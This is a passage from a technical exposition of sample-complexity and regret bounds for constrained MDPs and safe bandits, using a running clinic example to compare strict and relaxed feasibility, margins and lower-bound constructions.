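For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, Δ is 0.00025. The learner needs enough samples to estimate the constraint total of the returned policy to within 0.0002, and the remaining 0.00005 covers the error from stopping step 4 after finitely many rounds. Because the best permitted policy may appear worse than it is by up to Δ, the caution can lower the reward by up to 2Δλ\*. The proof allows for a λ\* of about 20 in the estimated problem, twice H/ζ, so the maximum loss is about 0.01, a tenth of ε.

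For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm is the same except that the threshold is lowered to b − 3ε/8. The best permitted policy then still meets the threshold in the estimated problem, even if the estimates make it look slightly unsafe, so the algorithm gives up no reward to caution. In the same example, the constraint total has to be accurate only to within 0.0375, a tolerance nearly 200 times as coarse. Lowering the threshold also creates a margin of order ε in the estimated problem, so the relaxed version works even when the true margin ζ is zero.

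Steps 2 and 4 also matter for the factor S in the relaxed rate. The learner needs accurate value estimates only for the policies it computes. This takes fewer samples than estimating all S²A transition probabilities well, which would make every policy's estimated value accurate. But the learner chooses its policies using the same samples it uses to evaluate them, so a policy may look good by chance. Vaswani and colleagues restrict λ to a finite grid and use the random amounts in step 2 to show that each computed policy belongs to a short list. For any given state-action pair, one could write down this list without seeing that pair's samples. Checking every policy on it adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of samples.

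Setting Δ in the strict version requires knowing ζ. If ζ is unknown, the learner can first estimate it by ignoring the original reward and looking for the policy with the highest constraint total. Vaswani and colleagues prove that about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples are enough to estimate ζ to within 20%. For ε = 0.1 and H = 10, this is one ten-thousandth of the main sample requirement, ignoring constants and logarithms.

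The computation is much less practical. In the proof, the number of rounds in step 4 grows like 1/ζ⁴. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the formula allows up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds, each of which requires solving a whole MDP. The matching rates establish how much data a learner needs, but this analysis doesn't show that the learner can process the data in a reasonable time.

Because the rates are minimax, they can also overstate how many extra samples strict feasibility requires on an ordinary problem. In the one-visit clinic, the longest possible horizon is a single step and ζ is 0.2, so the bound on the exchange rate is 5. The true rate is 1, which means that an error of 0.01 in the average side effects lowers the benefit by only about 0.01. A learner given this rate could tighten the limit by an amount of order ε and would need about as many samples as under relaxed feasibility. The algorithm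 above would not do this, since it sets Δ using ζ alone.

### Why the learner has to check every action

To prove the lower bound, Vaswani and colleagues build the two-armed bandit into a CMDP. The learner starts at the top of a binary tree and can reach any of S + 1 small sub-problems, or gadgets, numbered 0 to S. In each gadget it first turns left or right.

Turning right leads to a permanent state with no reward and a constraint total of b + ζ, like arm 2. Turning left leads to a waiting state, where each step gives a reward of 1 and a smaller constraint reward. The learner has A actions there, each with its own probability of staying for another step. After leaving the waiting state, the learner receives no more reward of either kind. A longer stay therefore increases both totals, but even the longest leaves the constraint total below b. In gadget 0, the waiting state has only one action.

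The learner faces one of SA + 1 possible environments. In the base environment, the action in gadget 0 has a slightly higher probability of staying than all the other actions, which are identical. Each of the remaining SA environments raises the probability of staying for one of those other actions above that of the action in gadget 0.

This example uses γ = 0.9, b = 4 and ζ = 0.1, and leaves out the walk through the tree. The constraint reward in the waiting state is 0.78 per step, and turning right gives a constraint total of 4.1. If the probability of staying is p, the reward for turning left is 1/(1 − 0.9p), as in the two-state MDP of the first section.

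| Action in the waiting state | Probability of staying | Reward for turning left | Constraint total for turning left | Largest safe probability of turning left | Expected reward of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8889 | 5.00 | 3.900 | 50.0% | 2.50 |
| The action in gadget 0 | 0.8898 | 5.02 | 3.916 | 54.2% | 2.72 |
| The changed action | 0.8907 | 5.04 | 3.931 | 59.2% | 2.99 |

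The rewards for turning left differ by less than 1%. But the constraint totals are so close to the threshold that a tiny improvement lets the learner turn left much more often, which raises the expected reward from 2.50 to 2.99.

Suppose the learner must be within ε = 0.2 of the best. In the base environment it has to rely mainly on gadget 0, because an ordinary action loses 0.22. If one of the other actions has been changed, relying on gadget 0 loses 0.26, so the learner has to find the changed action. It can't guess, because if it turned left 59.2% of the time and the action were ordinary, the constraint total would be 3.98, making the policy unsafe.

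The learner can tell a changed action from an ordinary one only by sampling it, and their probabilities of staying differ by less than 0.002. The inequalities in the first section imply that the learner needs about 31,000 samples of that action to bring the unavoidable chance of error below 25%. It has to do this for each of the SA actions, as in the unconstrained lower bound.

Without a constraint, the learner would turn left every time, and the choice of action would change its reward by at most 0.04. To produce the same gaps of 0.22 and 0.26 without a constraint, the rewards for turning left would have to be about 5.00, 5.22 and 5.49. The learner could detect such differences with about 230 samples per action, so in this example the constraint multiplies the number of samples needed by about 140.

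In the general construction, the expected times in the waiting state differ by an amount of order ε′ = (1−γ)ζε. Any algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ in all SA + 1 environments needs an average of at least c·log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε′²) samples of each action in the base environment, where c is a constant. Summing over SA actions gives the strict rate. The result holds for small ε and δ and for γ close enough to 1. The condition on γ is needed because the walk through the tree takes about log S steps, and heavy discounting would leave little reward at the end.

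### Long-run averages

Discounting gives less weight to later steps, so the average reward per step may be a better measure for a system that runs indefinitely. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study this case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, again with a generative model. Their rates replace 1/(1−γ) with two quantities that describe how long the system takes to settle.

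The first is the transient time B. Under a given policy, a process may spend time in some states and then leave them for good. B is an upper bound on the average time before it does, for every starting state and every deterministic policy. If patients spend an average of 20 weeks in an assessment phase before they join the clinic's permanent caseload, B must be at least 20.

The second is H, which here is an upper bound on the bias span of both the reward and the constraint reward, not the horizon of the discounted problem. A good starting state can increase the total reward without changing the long-run average. The bias of a state is the expected total by which the rewards from that state onwards exceed the long-run average, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. Suppose a patient earns the clinic 1 in a mild week and 0 in a severe one, and has a 10% chance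 of switching each week. The long-run average is 0.5 from either starting state, but starting in a mild week is worth 5 more in total than starting in a severe one, so the span is 5.

The relaxed rate of Wei and colleagues is SA(B+H)/ε² and their strict rate is SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²), both up to logarithmic factors. The margin ζ is here an average per step, between 0 and 1. Strict feasibility therefore multiplies the rate by one over the square of the margin per step. The same is true in the discounted case, where the factor was (horizon/ζ)² and the margin per step is ζ/horizon.

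These upper bounds assume a limit on how much random variation can accumulate in a policy's future rewards. The learner must also know B and H and, for strict feasibility, a lower bound on ζ. It uses these values to replace the average-reward problem with a discounted one whose horizon is long enough to make the difference negligible. For B + H = 25, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the horizon is 4,000 steps under relaxed feasibility and 320,000 steps under strict feasibility.

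The matching lower bound, of order SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²), covers only balanced learners, which take the same number of samples from every state-action pair. For learners that choose their samples as they go, Wei and colleagues prove a bound of order SAH/(ε²ζ²), which does not depend on B.

The part of the balanced bound that contains B comes from an example with six relevant states. The learner can go to a permanent state with an average reward of 0 and a constraint value of b + ζ, or to a waiting state. From the waiting state, one action leads to a permanent state with an average reward of ½ and a constraint value of b − ζ. An equal mix of these two permanent states earns ¼, as in the two-armed bandit. Every other action keeps the learner in the waiting state for about B steps, then leads to a permanent state with a reward of either 1 or 0, with 0 slightly more likely. In the alternative environment,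 one of these actions makes 1 slightly more likely instead.

With ε = 1/16, finding this action raises the best achievable reward by about 0.008, whether ζ is 0.1 or 0.01. But its probability of leading to the good state differs from that of the other actions by 0.0125 when ζ is 0.1 and by only 0.00125 when ζ is 0.01, so a learner needs about 100 times as many samples to detect the smaller difference. Only about one sample in B is informative, because the rest don't show the process leaving the waiting state, and this multiplies the number of samples needed by B.

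All the uncertain actions in this example belong to a single state. The remaining S − 6 states are unreachable, and a learner free to choose its samples could ignore them. A balanced learner has to sample them anyway, so the factor S in this part of the bound comes from the sampling rule, not the problem's difficulty. In the example behind the SAH bound, the uncertain actions are spread over a number of states proportional to S, so every learner has to sample them. If B is no larger than H, the two bounds agree up to a constant. If B is much larger, the results of Wei and colleagues leave a gap for learners that choose their own samples.

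The returned policy in this setting chooses a deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it forever. In the six-state example, the best permitted policy has an even chance of ending up in the state with constraint value b − ζ and staying there. Half of all runs therefore remain below the threshold permanently. The policy is still strictly feasible because the constraint applies to the average over the initial choice. A clinic that used such a policy separately for each patient would be safe on average, but not for every patient.

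### Several constraints at once

Real systems often have more than one limit. A treatment, for example, might have to keep side effects, cost and waiting times within bounds. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to d constraints in a discounted CMDP, giving each constraint its own multiplier. The extended algorithm needs about dSA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples under relaxed feasibility and d³SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) under strict feasibility.

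With three constraints, relaxed feasibility takes three times as many samples as with one, and strict feasibility takes 27 times as many. Earlier algorithms sometimes need fewer samples. For relaxed feasibility, Buckley and colleagues cite the method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, which needs about S²A log(d)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. This number grows more slowly with d but faster with S, so the method is preferable only if there are many constraints compared with the number of states. For strict feasibility, they cite a rate of dSA/((1−γ)⁶ζ²ε²) by Bai and colleagues, which is lower than their own whenever d² exceeds 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, that means four or more constraints.

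At least one factor of d in the new rates comes from the multipliers. The analysis has to cover every combination of multiplier values on a d-dimensional grid. The number of combinations grows exponentially with d, and the sample size depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows in proportion to d.

The other two factors in the strict rate may be avoidable. Suppose one policy exceeds all d thresholds by at least ζ. If all the thresholds rise by x, the learner can again replace the best permitted policy with this safe one a fraction x/ζ of the time. This loses at most x/((1−γ)ζ) in reward, however many constraints there are, so the required accuracy of each estimate need not depend on d.

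Buckley and colleagues state upper bounds, which don't establish that any dependence on d is necessary. The lower bound for one constraint still applies to problems with d constraints, because every policy may satisfy the other d − 1. No algorithm can therefore avoid the factor 1/ζ² when there are more constraints, but this lower bound doesn't determine how much harder each additional constraint must make the problem.

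## The cost of obeying the constraint in every round

A learner with a simulator can collect all its samples before it acts, but a clinic that learns from real patients and must keep every policy within the limit can collect only the samples the limit allows. The clinic needs a known safe action to start, and the known safe margin m = τ − c0 then determines how much it can try other actions.

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for bandits. The limit applies to the expected cost of each round's policy, so the arm that the policy picks may have a cost above the limit. The learner can therefore play an untested arm with a small probability and the safe arm otherwise.

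### How much of an untested drug the margin permits

Suppose the clinic's old drug has a known cost c0 and its new drug has an unknown cost c. If the clinic gives the new drug with probability w, the expected cost is c0 + w(c − c0). To be safe, the clinic has to replace c with c⁺, the highest cost that its data leave plausible. The largest weight it can give the new drug is then

w = m / (c⁺ − c0),

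or 1 if c⁺ is no higher than τ.

For the first patient in the earlier example (c0 = 0.2, a limit of 0.3 and no cost above 1), this weight is 1/8. S-OPS, an algorithm in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, starts the same way. In its first episode, it follows the known safe policy with a probability (7/8 in this example) high enough to satisfy the limit even if the alternative had the highest possible cost. It then recalculates this probability for each episode from its latest upper estimates of the costs.

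How quickly w rises depends on how quickly c⁺ falls. Suppose the new drug's true cost is exactly τ, so the clinic could give it to everybody if it knew this. Suppose the noise has unit variance and c⁺ is one standard deviation above the true cost after n samples of the new drug, so c⁺ = τ + 1/√n. The permitted weight is then m/(m + 1/√n), which is about m√n while n is well below 1/m². With m = 0.1, the permitted weight is 1/6 after four samples and 1/3 after 25.

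At a weight of w, the clinic needs 1/w patients on average to get the next sample. Adding up 1/(m√n), the approximate value of 1/w, over the first 1/m² samples gives about 2/m² patients, which is 200 for m = 0.1 and 20,000 for m = 0.01. The exact formula for w gives 3/m². After 1/m² samples, the uncertainty 1/√n has fallen to the margin m, and the clinic can give the new drug to half of its patients.

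An unrestricted clinic would need 1/m² patients to collect the same samples, so the limit makes this stage only two or three times as long. Most of the delay comes from the number of samples required. If the margin is one tenth as large, the error must also be one tenth as large, which takes a hundred times as many samples.

### When the loss ends and when it continues

The loss after this stage depends on how far the new drug's true cost is below the limit, a gap we call g. Until the clinic has 1/g² samples, it treats an average of 1/w − 1 = (1/√n − g)/m patients with the old drug for each patient on the new one. This adds up to 1/(mg) patients on the old drug. Once the clinic has 1/g² samples, c⁺ is no higher than τ, so every patient can receive the new drug and the loss ends.

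If the new drug's cost is exactly at the limit, g is zero and c⁺ never falls to τ. The share of patients on the old drug shrinks like 1/(m√n) but never reaches zero. If T is much larger than 1/m², about 2√T/m of the first T patients receive the old drug.

The table shows how many of a million patients receive the old drug according to this calculation. Multiplying this number by the difference in benefit between the drugs gives the regret.

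| Margin m | New drug's cost is 0.1 below the limit | 0.01 below the limit | Exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 181,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 828,000 |

A clinic that wanted more certainty might set c⁺ three standard deviations above its estimate. The numbers in the two middle columns would then be nine times as large, and those in the last column up to three times as large.

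For a fixed number of patients, the entries in the middle columns become those in the last column as the gap g shrinks. A gap of 1/√T is only just detectable after T samples, and substituting it for g in 1/(mg) gives √T/m.

The loss also continues if the best policy is a mixture. Pacchiano and colleagues note that a bandit with one constraint always has a best policy that uses at most two arms. If it needs two, it mixes them to use the whole allowance, which leaves no gap. In the one-visit clinic, this policy gives the medium dose (cost 0.2, benefit 0.6) and the high dose (cost 0.4, benefit 0.8) with equal probability.

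Suppose the clinic knows the medium dose's cost exactly and the high dose's cost to within u. It can then safely give the high dose with probability 0.1/(0.2 + u) instead of ½. With u = 0.02, this probability is 45%, and the clinic loses about 0.009 in reward per patient. In general, if the safe arm is m below the limit and the second arm is m above it, the learner loses about u/(4m) times the difference in reward in each round. About half of the patients receive the high dose, so u is about √(2/t) after t patients. The total loss is then about 1.4√T, or 1,400 over a million patients.

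A small margin doesn't always lead to a large loss when learning a mixture. If the medium dose had a cost of 0.29, m would be only 0.01, but the best policy would give the high dose to 9% of patients. The total loss would be about 1.1√T, slightly less than before. The rate √T/m applies to harder problems, in which the costs of the two arms differ by an amount comparable to m.

### An additive lower bound

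So far, the calculations have assumed that the clinic uses confidence bounds in a particular way. A lower bound has to cover every algorithm. Pacchiano and colleagues prove one for K arms whose mean rewards and costs are between 0 and 1, where the learner knows that one arm is safe and must keep each round's expected cost within τ. They show that no algorithm can have worst-case regret of a lower order than

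max{ √(KT), 1/m² }.

The margin is in a separate term that doesn't depend on T, so its effect is additive. With four arms and m = 0.01, the margin term is 10,000, ignoring constants. It is the larger of the two terms for the first 25 million rounds. After that, the bound is the same as for a bandit with no constraint.

Two environments are enough to show where a term of order 1/m² comes from. In environment A, the new drug's cost is m below the limit. In environment B, it is m above. The new drug has the higher benefit in both, by an amount D, and the clinic must obey the limit throughout with probability 95%. Consider the first 1/(2m²) patients:

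1. In B, a policy is safe only if it gives the new drug with probability at most ½. The clinic stays at or below ½ throughout with probability at least 95%, so on average at most 52.5% of these patients receive the new drug.
2. Each patient on the new drug adds 2m² to the divergence between the environments. The total is at most 0.525.
3. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the probability of exceeding ½ in B plus the probability of never exceeding it in A is at least 0.295. The first of these is at most 0.05, so the second is at least 0.245.
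4. In A, the best policy gives everybody the new drug. A clinic that never exceeds ½ loses at least D/2 per patient.

The expected regret in A is therefore at least about 0.06D/m². With D = 0.2, this is 1.2 for m = 0.1 and 120 for m = 0.01. The confidence-bound calculation gives a loss of D/m² for the same problem (g = m), which is about 16 times as large but grows at the same rate.

Pacchiano and colleagues also tested their algorithm on four arms with a safe arm of cost 0, and its regret rose as they lowered the limit. The lowest limit they report is 0.2, so these experiments didn't include the small margins where the 1/m² term would matter most.

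Their upper bound is of order √(KT)/m, up to logarithmic factors, so √T is multiplied by 1/m, whereas in their lower bound the margin only adds a constant. With m = 0.01 and a very large T, the upper bound is larger by a factor of 100. The confidence-bound calculation suggests that the upper bound is closer to the truth, because the additive term covers only problems where the loss stops accumulating.

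### A lower bound in which the margin multiplies √T

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves a lower bound of order √T/m using a problem where the loss continues. The bound uses the Slater margin, which equals the known policy's margin in this problem because the known policy is also the safest.

The problem has one state and two actions, and the limit on expected cost is ½. The safe action has an expected cost of ½ − m and gives no reward. The other action gives a reward of ½, and its expected cost is ½ + ε in the first environment and exactly ½ in the second. Each observed cost is either 0 or 1. The proof sets ε = √2/(4√T), which is about 0.00035 when T, the number of rounds, is a million, and requires m to be at least ε.

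In the first environment, a policy must give the safe action a weight of at least ε/(ε + m) to obey the limit. In the second, the best policy never uses the safe action. But ε is so small that T observations aren't enough to distinguish the environments reliably, so a learner that is safe in the first will usually play the safe action almost as often in the second, losing ½ each time.

By the theorem, regret in the second environment is at least √(2T)/(32m) with probability about ¾, minus a small allowance for the chance that the safety guarantee fails. The proof uses ε²T as an upper bound on the divergence, but for costs of 0 or 1 the divergence can be about 2ε²T. This lowers the probability to about 65% but doesn't affect the rate. The table gives the values for a million rounds.

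| Margin m | Weight that the safe action needs in the first environment | Regret from the same weight in the second | Regret in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35% | 1,760 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 17,100 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 26% | 131,000 | 44,000 |

The paper is about losses chosen by an adversary, but the rewards in this proof are fixed, and the learner may even know them. The problem is an ordinary two-armed bandit with a known safe arm, which is one of the problems that Pacchiano and colleagues studied. So for two arms, their upper bound has the right dependence on T and m, up to logarithmic factors.

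The new bound also implies an additive lower bound of order 1/m². Because m must be at least ε, T must be at least 1/(8m²). At that horizon the theorem gives a lower bound on regret of 1/(64m²), and the bound is larger for longer horizons.

The continuing loss also occurs when the best policy is a single action rather than a mixture, as in the second environment, where that action's cost is exactly at the limit. The learner can never confirm that the action is safe, because however many observations it has, a cost slightly above the limit would fit them almost as well.

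The bound also applies to learners that occasionally break the limit, as long as their total violation grows more slowly than √T. This includes the constant-violation algorithms described earlier. The theorem can't extend much further, because a learner that always played the better action would have a total violation of only εT, or about 0.35√T, in the first environment and no regret in the second. Over a million rounds, a violation allowance of 354 would be enough to do this.

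The regret also depends on the safe action's reward. In the later *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) replace the factor 1/m in their upper bounds with (1 − r0)/m, where r0 is the safe action's reward and 1 is the highest possible reward. A safe action with r0 = 0.9 and m = 0.01 gives a factor of 10, the same as one with r0 = 0 and m = 0.1. A clinic whose old drug is already good can keep using it longer without losing much.

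This assumes that the learner knows c0. If it knows only that the action is safe, it can first play that action until it has estimated the margin to within a factor of about two. When the margin m is small, this takes on the order of 1/m² rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. Each of these rounds loses at most 1 − r0, so not knowing the margin adds a one-time loss.

### When every single action has to be safe

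In all these results, the clinic may give some patients a drug whose cost is above the limit, provided that the average cost is low enough. A stricter rule would require every treatment given to have an expected cost within the limit. The clinic could then no longer choose at random between safe and unsafe drugs, because giving any patient an unsafe drug would break the rule.

Pacchiano and colleagues point out that an ordinary bandit can't be solved under this rule, because using the safe arm gives no information about the cost of any other arm. Even with a larger margin, the clinic is in the same position as the earlier one whose old drug was exactly at the limit. It can almost never try the new drug, so regret grows linearly if that drug is safe and better.

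The clinic can still learn if it can blend treatments within a single patient, for example by moving a fraction v of the way from the old combination of doses to the new one. If costs are linear in the doses, the blend has a cost of c0 + v(c − c0), the same expression as for a random mixture, so the margin permits the same fraction, m/(c⁺ − c0). This requires the set of actions to be star-convex around the safe action, meaning it includes every point on the straight line from the safe action to any other action.

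*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* applies this method where the constraint is a minimum reward. Its algorithm explores by playing blends of the baseline arm and randomly chosen arms. It plays the most promising arm only when a lower confidence bound on that arm's reward is above the minimum.

Blending yields less information than mixing. If one patient in eight receives the new drug, the clinic gets one full sample for every eight patients. If every patient receives a blend with v = 1/8, the new drug's effect on each observation is only an eighth as large while the noise is the same, so the clinic needs 64 patients to learn as much as from one full sample. In general, a mixture that gives the new drug to a fraction w of patients provides w full samples per patient, while a blend containing a fraction v of the new drug provides the equivalent of v².

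This makes the early stage slower. The table shows roughly how many patients the clinic needs under each of the two methods before it can use a weight or fraction of one half. It assumes a limit of 0.3, a new drug whose cost is exactly at the limit, and a c⁺ of at most 1.

| Margin m | Random mixture | Blend within each patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 290 | 960 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 145,000 |

The difference later fades because v and v² both approach 1. The slower start adds a loss of order log(1/m)/m², but over a long horizon the total is still of order √T/m. This agrees with the upper bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues, which contain the same factor (1 − r0)/m for blends as for mixtures.

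The lower bound of order √T/m also holds here. In the two-action problem, a learner that has to blend the actions needs the same minimum fraction of the safe action in the first environment. Its observations can't be more informative than full samples of the other action, so the environments remain just as hard to tell apart, for instance when the noise is normally distributed. A ban on unsafe actions therefore makes regret linear if blending is impossible, but preserves the √T/m rate if costs and rewards are linear and the actions form a star-convex set.

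### A limit at every step of an MDP

In an MDP, a safe action can still lead to a state from which every action is unsafe. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies this problem for episodes of H steps. The cost at each step depends on the state, the action and the next state, and must never exceed the limit. An action is unsafe if any possible next state, however unlikely, would put the cost above the limit.

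The learner starts with a known safe set of states and actions that it can stay inside for a whole episode. It must also know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that without this knowledge a safe learner can't have sublinear regret. If it wrongly believes that the best action could lead to an unsafe state, it will never try that action. If it overlooks a possible unsafe state, it may end up there.

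In the model, transition probabilities and costs are linear functions of d features. The theorem's margin is the gap between the limit and the highest known safe cost at any step of the episode, minus an allowance for how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. With a limit of 0.3, known safe costs of at most 0.2 and an allowance of 0.04, the margin is 0.06.

Writing m for this reduced margin and K for the number of episodes, they state that any safe algorithm has worst-case regret of at least

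max{ dH√K/(16√2), H/(24m²) },

provided that K is at least 32 times this bound. As in the 2020 theorem for bandits, the margin enters as an additive term. With five features, ten steps and m = 0.01, the condition requires at least about 133,000 episodes. The margin term is then about 4,200, and it remains the larger of the two until about 3.6 million episodes.

The proof of the margin term uses two environments that differ in the cost of one action, which is m above the limit in the first environment and m below it in the second, where the action gives more reward than any other safe action. The choice at the first step determines which state the learner stays in for the rest of the episode. Each use of the action whose cost differs adds 2m² to the divergence, so the learner must use it at least 1/(4m²) times on average before the divergence reaches ½. The proof then counts the regret from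 these uses in the first environment.

But the action is unsafe in the first environment, so a safe learner can use it there only in the rare event that its safety guarantee fails. The environments as described contain no blends that would let it learn about the action indirectly. It would therefore almost never try the action in either environment, and its regret in the second would grow linearly with K. The stated bound is true for these two environments but much too low.

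The hard example also lacks the star-convexity that Shi and colleagues assume for their algorithm, so it doesn't measure how slowly a learner must proceed when it can use blends. The two-action problem with blending does measure this, because it fits their model as an episode with one choice and one possible next state. It gives a lower bound of order √K/m, so the factor 1/m in their upper bound is necessary.

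## Lower bounds that depend on the individual problem

The lower bounds in the last section describe the hardest problem with a given margin, but a particular clinic may face a much easier one. An instance-dependent bound comes from comparing the clinic's problem with the most similar problem in which the clinic should act differently. A safety constraint changes which problems can be used in this comparison, which can make learning harder or easier.

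### A rival drug must be both safe and better

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, study a bandit in which the learner may pull unsafe arms but pays for doing so. In the clinic, each patient receives one drug, and the clinic observes that patient's benefit and side-effect cost. Suppose both observations carry independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The best permitted choice is the single drug with the highest benefit among those whose cost is within the limit τ. (A mixture that includes an unsafe drug doesn't count as safe here.)

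Let Δ be the amount by which drug i's benefit falls short of the best permitted drug's, and let Γ be the amount by which its cost exceeds τ. Δ is zero if there is no shortfall, and Γ is zero if there is no excess. Each patient given drug i adds the larger of Δ and Γ to the regret, so a high benefit can't make up for a violation.

The lower bound covers only consistent learners, and its proof has four steps:

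1. The rival environment is a copy of the clinic in which only drug i is different. Its benefit is now slightly above the best permitted drug's, and its cost is no higher than τ, so drug i is the right choice. If drug i was both inferior and unsafe, correcting only one of these faults would still leave it the wrong choice.
2. Each patient on drug i adds Δ²/2 to the divergence between the environments through the observed benefit, and Γ²/2 through the observed cost. Patients on other drugs add nothing.
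3. Let A be the event that more than half of the patients receive drug i. With a consistent learner, A is very unlikely in the original clinic, and its opposite is very unlikely in the rival. Both probabilities shrink almost as fast as 1/T.
4. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the sum of these probabilities is at least ½ exp(−divergence), so the divergence must grow to about log T.

If N is the expected number of patients on drug i, then for large T

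N ≥ 2 log(T) / (Δ² + Γ²), approximately.

Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for benefits and side effects that are each present or absent. The denominator in their bound is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one for the benefit and one for the side effect. With normally distributed noise, the divergences become Δ²/2 and Γ²/2. Their proof uses the same rival environment but a different inequality in step 4.

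### How a limit can make learning easier

Suppose the clinic treats a million patients, and one drug has Δ = 0.1 and Γ = 0.5. The bound is 27.6/0.26, or about 106 patients. If the clinic could use only the difference in benefit, it would need about 2,760. The limit helps because the clinic can reject the drug for its side effects long before it can be sure that its benefit is lower. Each of these patients adds 0.5 to the regret instead of 0.1, but the total falls from 276 to 53.

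A limit can also make learning harder by changing which treatment is best. If the one-visit clinic has to choose a single dose, the limit rules out the high dose, so the medium dose becomes the best choice.

| Dose | Patients needed to rule it out, no limit | Regret | Patients needed to rule it out, with the limit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 173 | 69 | 691 | 138 |
| Medium | 691 | 138 | (best) | 0 |
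| High | (best) | 0 | 2,763 | 276 |
| Total | 864 | 207 | 3,454 | 414 |

The limit doubles the regret in this case because the clinic has to establish that the high dose is 0.1 over the limit, a smaller difference than any it had to detect before. For a drug like this, whose only fault is its side effects, the bound on regret is 2 log(T)/Γ. The gap-dependent bound on step-wise violation has a similar form.

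Real differences can be much smaller. Chen and colleagues ran simulations based on a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug. They treated infections as the side effect and set a limit of 0.21 on the infection rate. The last column gives their lower bound for 50,000 patients.

| Dose | Response rate | Infection rate | Lower bound on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 | 446 |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 | 264 |
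| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 | (best) |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 | 337,000 |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 | 566 |

The bound for 150 mg is more than six times the number of patients in the simulation. Since it applies in the limit of large T, it isn't useful for that dose at this scale. Confusing 75 mg with 150 mg also does little harm, because even giving 150 mg to all 50,000 patients would add only 200 to the regret.

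When the differences are larger, the bound can be accurate. In another simulation with 50,000 rounds, one of four arms exceeded the limit by 0.1 and had the same reward as the best safe arm. The formula gives about 537 pulls of this arm, and an algorithm by Chen and colleagues pulled it about 550 times. Two algorithms designed to find safe mixtures pulled it at least 8,000 times.

A limit helps only if the clinic is allowed to try the unsafe drug. In the first example, all 106 patients receive a drug that is 0.5 over the limit. If every treatment has to be safe and the clinic can't blend drugs, it can almost never try this drug, even in the rival environment where the drug is safe and best. A learner that obeys this rule can't be consistent, so the logarithmic bound doesn't apply to it.

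If the clinic has an old drug with a known margin of 0.1 and the limit applies to mixtures, the clinic can give the new drug to at most one patient in six. Collecting 106 observations would then take about 640 patients, and more in practice, because the clinic doesn't know the new drug's cost at first. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds that requiring safety in every round adds a term to the sample complexity of its algorithm, because the algorithm has to go through a forced exploration phase.

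### When the best action lies on an unknown boundary

The logarithmic bound assumes a finite list of drugs. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) study treatments that combine drugs in any amounts, with linear benefits and costs, in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (later renamed *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*). The permitted treatments form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and at least one of its corners is always a best permitted treatment. If the clinic knew all the sides, it would only have to compare finitely many corners, and its regret could grow as slowly as log²(T).

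If some sides are unknown, this is no longer possible. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which either the expected regret or the expected violation is at least of order √T, even though every other corner is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. Regret and violation both count only positive amounts.

For example, suppose the clinic can give one drug at any dose x between 0 and 1. The benefit is x, and the side-effect level is kx, which must not exceed 0.25. The unknown k is either 0.4995 or 0.5005, so the largest safe dose is about 0.5005 or 0.4995, respectively. The other corners are easy to reject, since a dose of 0 has no benefit and a dose of 1 is about 0.25 over the limit.

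But each patient adds at most 0.0000005 to the divergence between the two cases, so a million patients add at most 0.5. If k is 0.5005 and the clinic gives at least half of its patients a dose of 0.5 or more, the violation is at least 125. If k is 0.4995 and the clinic gives more than half of them less than 0.5, its regret is at least 250. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, one of these mistakes has a probability of at least 15%, so either the expected violation or the expected regret is at least 19. With a hundred times as many patients and values of k ten times as close together, this bound becomes 190.

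In an ordinary bandit, regret of order √T requires two actions that are almost equally good. Here the corners can be far apart, and the difficulty is locating the best one precisely. This difficulty disappears if the clinic must choose from a finite list of clearly different doses.

Although a learner can't locate the boundary exactly, it can find out which limits matter. Suppose a treatment uses amounts x₁ and x₂ and has a benefit of x₁ + 2x₂. The clinic knows that x₁ must be at least x₂ and at most 1, but it doesn't know that x₂ can't exceed ½. The best treatment is (1, ½), with a benefit of 2. A learner might wrongly aim for the corner (½, ½), where the benefit is 1.5.

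An algorithm whose estimates can be off by ρ may place this corner as far out as (½ + ρ, ½ + ρ), where the benefit is 1.5 + 3ρ. As long as its confidence bounds hold, Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses only treatments whose true benefit is at least 2 − ρ, so it can make this mistake only while ρ is at least 1/8.

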